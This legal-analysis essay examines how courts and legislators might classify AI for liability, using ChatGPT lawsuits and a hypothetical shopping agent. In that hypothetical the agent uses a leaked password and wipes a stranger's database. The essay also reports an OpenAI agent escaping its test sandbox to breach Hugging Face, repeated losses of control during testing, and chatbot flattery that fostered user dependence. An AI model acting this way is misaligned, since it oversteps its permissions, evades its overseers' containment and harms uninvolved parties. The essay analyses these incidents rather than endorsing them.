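More lawsuits followed. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court approved joint handling of twelve California cases against OpenAI (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*). The petitioners alleged that ChatGPT had killed or injured users by encouraging psychological dependence. The design defects they listed were its memory of intimate details, humanlike manner, flattery, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability.

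The group's official title is "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI supported joint handling. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. If the court accepts that description, the strict liability claims could fail, while the negligence claims could continue.

Flattery will be difficult to classify because it appears in the words of the answers, like expression, but may result partly from an engineering decision. OpenAI has said that a training signal based on users' ratings may have contributed to flattery in GPT-4o. A court could examine the decision to use that signal without judging any particular sentence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that lawyers will focus on obtaining internal safety tests and records of known risks, which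 could show whether OpenAI had considered a safer way to train the model.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that claimants filed four more cases in San Francisco on 14 October and that their lawyers expect these cases to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Those suits depend less on whether AI is classified as a product or a service, since a company can mislead customers of either.

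Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it was not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT could not be considered a product, let alone a defective one. Garcia's case also came under Florida law, but she could point to missing features such as age checks. The facts that a chatbot gives a criminal are closer to the information that courts have usually excluded from product liability.

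In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict shows that plaintiffs can win without settling whether software is a product. It also shows that a jury can find fault in how a company designed a system without blaming the company for each thing the system displayed. Because the verdict was for negligence, it does not establish that strict liability applies to software.

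### A chatbot as a lawyer

An insurer's case against OpenAI treats ChatGPT more like a professional service. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued in federal court in Illinois in March, after a woman used ChatGPT in a legal dispute with the insurer over disability benefits. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports the allegation that faulty advice from the chatbot led her to breach a settlement. The insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, abusing the legal process and interfering with a contract. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*.

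OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (The Law Reporters) reports that the company describes ChatGPT as a tool and research aid, and says the woman was responsible for the arguments she made in court. This defence is stronger for bad legal arguments than for a wrong dose that a parent trusts. The woman could choose which arguments to file, and a judge could reject them, but the parent may have had no reason to doubt the dose.

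Classifying ChatGPT as a product would not help Nippon Life much, because American product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses. If a court treated ChatGPT as a professional service instead, it would have to decide whether to hold a general-purpose chatbot to the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer whenever someone asks it a legal question.

### How the word "software" affects a claim

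In American courts, defendants have called their systems software to distinguish them from the cars, water heaters and chairs that product liability law clearly covers. In Europe, calling a system software now helps claimants, because the new product liability directive lists software as a product. Arguing that AI is fundamentally different from software may therefore help a claimant in the United States but weaken a claim in Europe.

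Congress could remove much of this difference. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court. Claimants would no longer have to argue whether a chatbot is a service, but courts would still have to decide what makes a model's design defective.

In autumn 2026, senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The proposal is partly meant to give companies a stronger reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents. Such a law could apply when an agent damages a company's servers, but it would need to divide responsibility between the developer and the person who gave the agent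 its task.

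## Other categories proposed for AI

Lawyers, economists and engineers have compared AI with animals, employees, explosives, medicines and the printing press. Most of these comparisons suggest a rule, and the rules differ widely in how they would treat an accident caused by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find cheaper suppliers. The agent finds a wholesaler that shows its prices only to registered customers. It logs in with a password that someone left in a public file, and one of its commands wipes the wholesaler's order database, which costs $40,000 to restore. The wholesaler has never dealt with the shop or with the developer that runs the agent, and nobody told the agent to break in.

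Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers.

### Animals

Some people compare AI with animals because an animal such as a dog acts without step-by-step instructions, and training influences its behaviour without giving the owner full control. The legal rule associated with this comparison makes an animal's keeper liable for harm the animal does.

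In the United States, the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger is generally strictly liable for the injuries it causes, which means he must pay however carefully he kept it. Traditionally, a dog's keeper is strictly liable only if he knew that the dog was dangerous, for example because it had bitten someone before, although many states now have stricter laws on dog bites. If the agent is treated like a tiger, its keeper must pay the wholesaler, but if it is treated like a dog under the traditional rule, he is strictly liable only if he knew that it tended to use passwords it found.

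The law can sort animals into wild and domestic because people have centuries of experience with each species. Nobody has comparable experience with a model released three months ago. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so one break-in is evidence about all of them, whereas a bite is evidence about one dog. Keepers can learn from a break-in only if they hear of it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns of underreporting and cites two further incidents that came to light later, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026.

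It is also hard to say who counts as the agent's keeper. The shop gave it the task, but the agent runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can retrain it or switch it off. Animal law has few rules for the equivalent case, a breeder who keeps control of every dog he has sold.

### Employees and agents

Agency law fits AI agents in that they work on someone's behalf and decide for themselves how to do the job. An employer usually has to pay when an employee wrongfully harms someone in the course of the work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well.

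In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) adapt this idea to programs. They start from the fact that many legal rules depend on what a person knew or meant. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If a program has no intentions in the human sense, a company might escape such a rule by having the program make the statement.

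Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intentions and apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, to the people who design and use it. Ayres and Balkin think courts consider people's actual state of mind mainly to protect their liberty, since a speaker who fears being held liable for an honest mistake may say nothing. That reason doesn't apply to a program, because it has no liberty to protect.

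Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a human assistant had used the password to get the prices, the shop would probably have to pay, provided the court saw the break-in as part of the assistant's job. By this principle, the shop should pay for the AI agent too. For defamation, however, they compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers acted reasonably. Under that test, a careful shop and a careful developer would owe the wholesaler nothing. Their phrase "risky agents without intentions" covers both rules, even though the two give opposite results when everyone has been careful.

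The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. Employers rely partly on an employee's wish to avoid losing the job, paying damages or going to prison. The shop did not train the agent and cannot correct its behavior. If the agent followed an instruction that a stranger had hidden on a web page, it was arguably working for the stranger at the time.

Other lawyers keep the idea of AI as an actor but draw different conclusions from it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call expert-level AI agents a "new type of actor" and want developers to design them to obey the law. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, list factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

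Legal personhood, which corporations have, would let people sue the agent itself. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument against relying on personhood. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they act through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent may act with no such human behind it. The wholesaler also couldn't recover $40,000 from the agent unless someone had given it that much money.

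### Abnormally dangerous activities

A demolition company that uses explosives must generally pay for a neighbour's damaged walls even if it made no mistake. The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Like explosives, AI models pose some danger that even careful people cannot remove. As the aviation regulators found, nobody has a method for showing that a large model will never misbehave.

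Under a widely used American test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The shop's search for suppliers probably wouldn't qualify, because many businesses use AI for such tasks and a court might not regard a wiped database as physical harm.

A developer testing an unreleased frontier model is a better candidate. Few companies do this, and OpenAI's agent escaped from where the company meant to keep it, as the water escaped from the reservoir. But the injured company would still have to show that the risk remains highly significant even with reasonable precautions. Courts can draw on a long record of accidents when they assess blasting, but for tests of AI agents they have only a few recent incidents and little information about how many tests ended safely.

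The category also has to apply to a specific activity, because "AI" is too broad a term. It includes learned spam filters, which don't physically endanger property.

### Medicines

Engineers cannot work out all the effects of a model from its weights, just as chemists cannot work out all the effects of a new drug from its formula, so both have to test. Drug manufacturers must run trials and get approval before selling a drug.

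In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) explain why this rule is hard to copy. (Clark, who calls AI grown rather than made, co-founded Anthropic, which would be subject to whatever rule governments choose.) Drug regulators can draw on centuries of methods and statistics for predicting what a drug will do in the body, and car regulators on long experience of accidents and a well-developed engineering science. For AI, Hadfield and Clark say, people don't yet have the experience, and most of the methods don't exist.

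They give two reasons why the gap will be hard to close. People want AI to solve problems that they cannot solve themselves, which makes its answers hard to check. Developers also cannot anticipate every use of a general system. Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, so its maker can run trials on patients who have them, but an AI agent may look for suppliers one day and prepare a tax return the next.

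Another difficulty is that a drug's molecule stays the same during a trial that can take years, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Unlike drugs, models also face attackers who look for prompts that make them misbehave.

Hadfield and Clark therefore propose a market in regulation. A government would set the result it wants, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and competition would give the regulators a reason to invent better tests. The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, as sellers of mortgage bonds shopped around for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Under the proposal, the government would audit the private regulators against the required results. That should work for car accidents, which the police already count, but less well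 for harms that nobody yet knows how to measure.

Governments could also combine approval before sale with rules that apply afterward. An older article in Lawfare recommends layers of rules like those in aviation, where regulators approve each new type of aircraft and also regulate who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it can land. For AI, the later layers could limit what an approved agent may do without asking its user.

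None of this would repay the wholesaler. Approval might even weaken its claim. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocked many claims under state law, though the following year it allowed a claim over an approved drug.

### Cultural and social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what other people know. They think it is a mistake to regard the models as agents at all. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product and leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing and lets people rework it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier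 applicants.

They emphasize that a model's abilities come from other people's work. No single rule follows from this. Print eventually acquired editors, peer review and libel laws, and financial markets acquired deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Farrell and colleagues stress that people had to work to create these institutions and had to revise them repeatedly.

The comparison is most useful for questions about who gains and who loses. *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher-priced grade, at the expense of the farmers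 who had sold it to them. An AI system that reduces each job applicant to a score could be exploited in the same way, and rules about defective products would not address that.

The comparison is much less helpful in the wholesaler's case. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them larger would not change this, though they allowed that other kinds of AI might one day be more like agents. The follow-up still calls it a "category error" to see the models as developing into self-motivated agents. But a developer can turn a language model into an agent by letting it choose commands, run them and read the results. Unlike the library catalogue to which they compare language models, such an agent can log in to someone else's computer. The effect on the wholesaler's database is the same whether or not the agent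 has motives of its own.

### A "third entity"

In August 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*. In it, David C wrote that people had been used to the ideas of machine learning, which could tell whether a picture contained a cat, and artificial general intelligence, an imagined machine that would act like a person. Language models matched neither, so he thought it might be more useful to treat them as "a third entity that we don't yet fully understand".

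David C compared language models to beta software, an unfinished version that a company releases for testing. The comparison emphasizes what people don't yet know about the models, and it calls for caution. A firm might not let beta software make payments for its customers, for example. David C advised limiting what the model could do so that its owner could accept the worst outcome, and he gave the same advice in a later article on prompt injection. The shop could have followed this advice by letting the agent read public web pages but not log in anywhere.

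The advice is sound, though careful engineers already follow it with unreliable software. "Third entity" is a placeholder category. It serves as a warning not to trust old assumptions, but a court cannot use it to decide who should pay, and it should become less useful as researchers learn more.

### AI as normal technology

Two other positions hold that AI needs no category of its own. The better known comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They use the title to describe present AI, predict what AI will be in the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

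Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a new ability changes society only after people have built products with it and reorganised their work around them, which takes decades. They say safety concerns slow this down further. Their example is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was a prescription for antibiotics, which meant a doctor already suspected an infection. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation wherever AI enters an area with serious consequences, modelled on the trading curbs that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed.

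A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that the name isn't meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. This still leaves governments many options, since they treat electricity, cars and the internet very differently.

The writer Derek Thompson objected that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, which makes it abnormal and justifies extraordinary rules on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They consider a rule more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that restricting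 dangerous models would gain only a few months, because open models soon catch up. They would rather spend the effort on resilience, such as finding and repairing security holes in hospitals, schools and power grids.

The wholesaler's claim for damages has none of these three features, since it comes after the harm, it is aimed at the companies involved, and an ordinary court would hear it. The idea of resilience also applies, because the wholesaler could have cancelled the leaked password and kept a better backup.

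The Hugging Face break-in complicates the 2025 guide's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it, because OpenAI's agent was in a test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent able to reach the internet has in effect been deployed. But "deployment" would then include much of developers' testing, and regulators would have to supervise tests as well as products.

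Critics have also attacked the essay's reasoning. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects do not make a technology continuous with earlier ones, since something quite new can also spread slowly. A favorable review on the law site Jotwell points out that the essay's argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

The position has changed somewhat since 2025. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and call for serious reform of institutions as well as more resilience. This version of the "normal" view is compatible with a great deal of new law.

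### Regulating uses of software

The other position is that the law should regulate uses of software, whether or not the software is AI. Ellul (2022) argued for this in *Should we regulate Artificial Intelligence or some uses of software?*, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. One of his examples is a bank that uses a program to decide who gets a loan. A rule against discrimination should protect applicants equally whether the bank trained the program or wrote it by hand. If the rule covers only AI, a bank can avoid it by using a method just outside the definition. The dispute over whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act shows that this concern was justified.

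Ellul considers the objection that a rule for all software would overlook what is special about AI, which the Commission's draft had identified as opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. He replies that other software can have each of these features, and that some is deliberately opaque to protect privacy or trade secrets. If a bank's customers deserve an explanation, they deserve one whatever kind of program the bank uses. The methods of checking may differ, since an auditor of a trained model also has to examine its data, but Ellul would put those methods in technical guidelines rather than in the law.

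He also compares software to engines, saying that governments regulate aviation and transport, not every motor in a wristwatch. The comparison supports him less than he suggests. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's engines separately from the aircraft, because a component can be dangerous enough to need its own rules. They can do this because they know the engine's purpose. A foundation model has no settled use when its developer trains it, so a law that regulates only uses would not apply until someone had built a product. The AI Act regulates both uses and large models.

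In the wholesaler's case, a rule about use would forbid entering other people's computers without permission, by any means. Such laws exist, but legislators wrote them with human intruders in mind. The main US computer crime statute, for example, applies to someone who *intentionally* gets access without authorisation. Neither the shop owner nor the developer intended this break-in. A law whose wording is neutral about technology can therefore still fail to cover an AI agent, and Ayres and Balkin want to close that gap.

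### Who pays the wholesaler

If one of the companies was careless, the categories that include a rule about damages lead to largely the same result. If the developer knew that the agent sometimes used passwords it found, and released it without a check, the wholesaler could recover its loss by proving negligence. The developer would have no good reason to avoid paying under any of the comparisons. It might say that it could not have foreseen this particular break-in, but *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the path to the harm was new or obscure.

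The results differ when both companies took reasonable care.

| Category | Who pays if everyone was careful | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animal | The keeper, whether that is the shop or the developer | Who controls the agent |
| Domestic animal | Nobody, unless the keeper knew of the habit | Earlier incidents |
| Employee | The shop | Whether a human assistant would have been at fault |
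| Risky agent without intentions | The shop or nobody | Whether the court judges the agent's conduct or the companies' |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Probably nobody | How common the activity is and how great the risk |
| Medicine, cultural technology or "third entity" | The category does not say | Existing law |
| Normal technology or regulation by use | Whoever would pay for the same damage by an ordinary program | Existing law |

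Where nobody else pays, the wholesaler bears the loss. The choice of category can matter less for safety than for who bears the cost, as a calculation shows. Suppose the developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year and wipe a stranger's database once in every million tasks:

10 accidents × $40,000 = $400,000 a year

A check costing $1 million a year would prevent eight of the ten accidents and $320,000 of the $400,000 in losses. Under a negligence rule, a court that compared costs and benefits might well find it reasonable to omit the check, and the ten strangers would bear the full $400,000. Under strict liability, the developer would compensate them, at a cost of four cents a task. It still would not install the check, but it would have a reason to look for a cheaper one. If the check cost $200,000, either rule would give the developer a reason to install it. Ayres and Balkin want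 AI companies to bear the costs of the risks they impose on others, but a standard of reasonable care would not achieve that when the check costs $1 million.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, without relying on any of these comparisons. Boone reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public, and accuses it of developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

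*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If some of those incidents happened before July, they would help show that OpenAI had been careless, and would also satisfy the old rule that holds owners liable for a dog that has bitten before.
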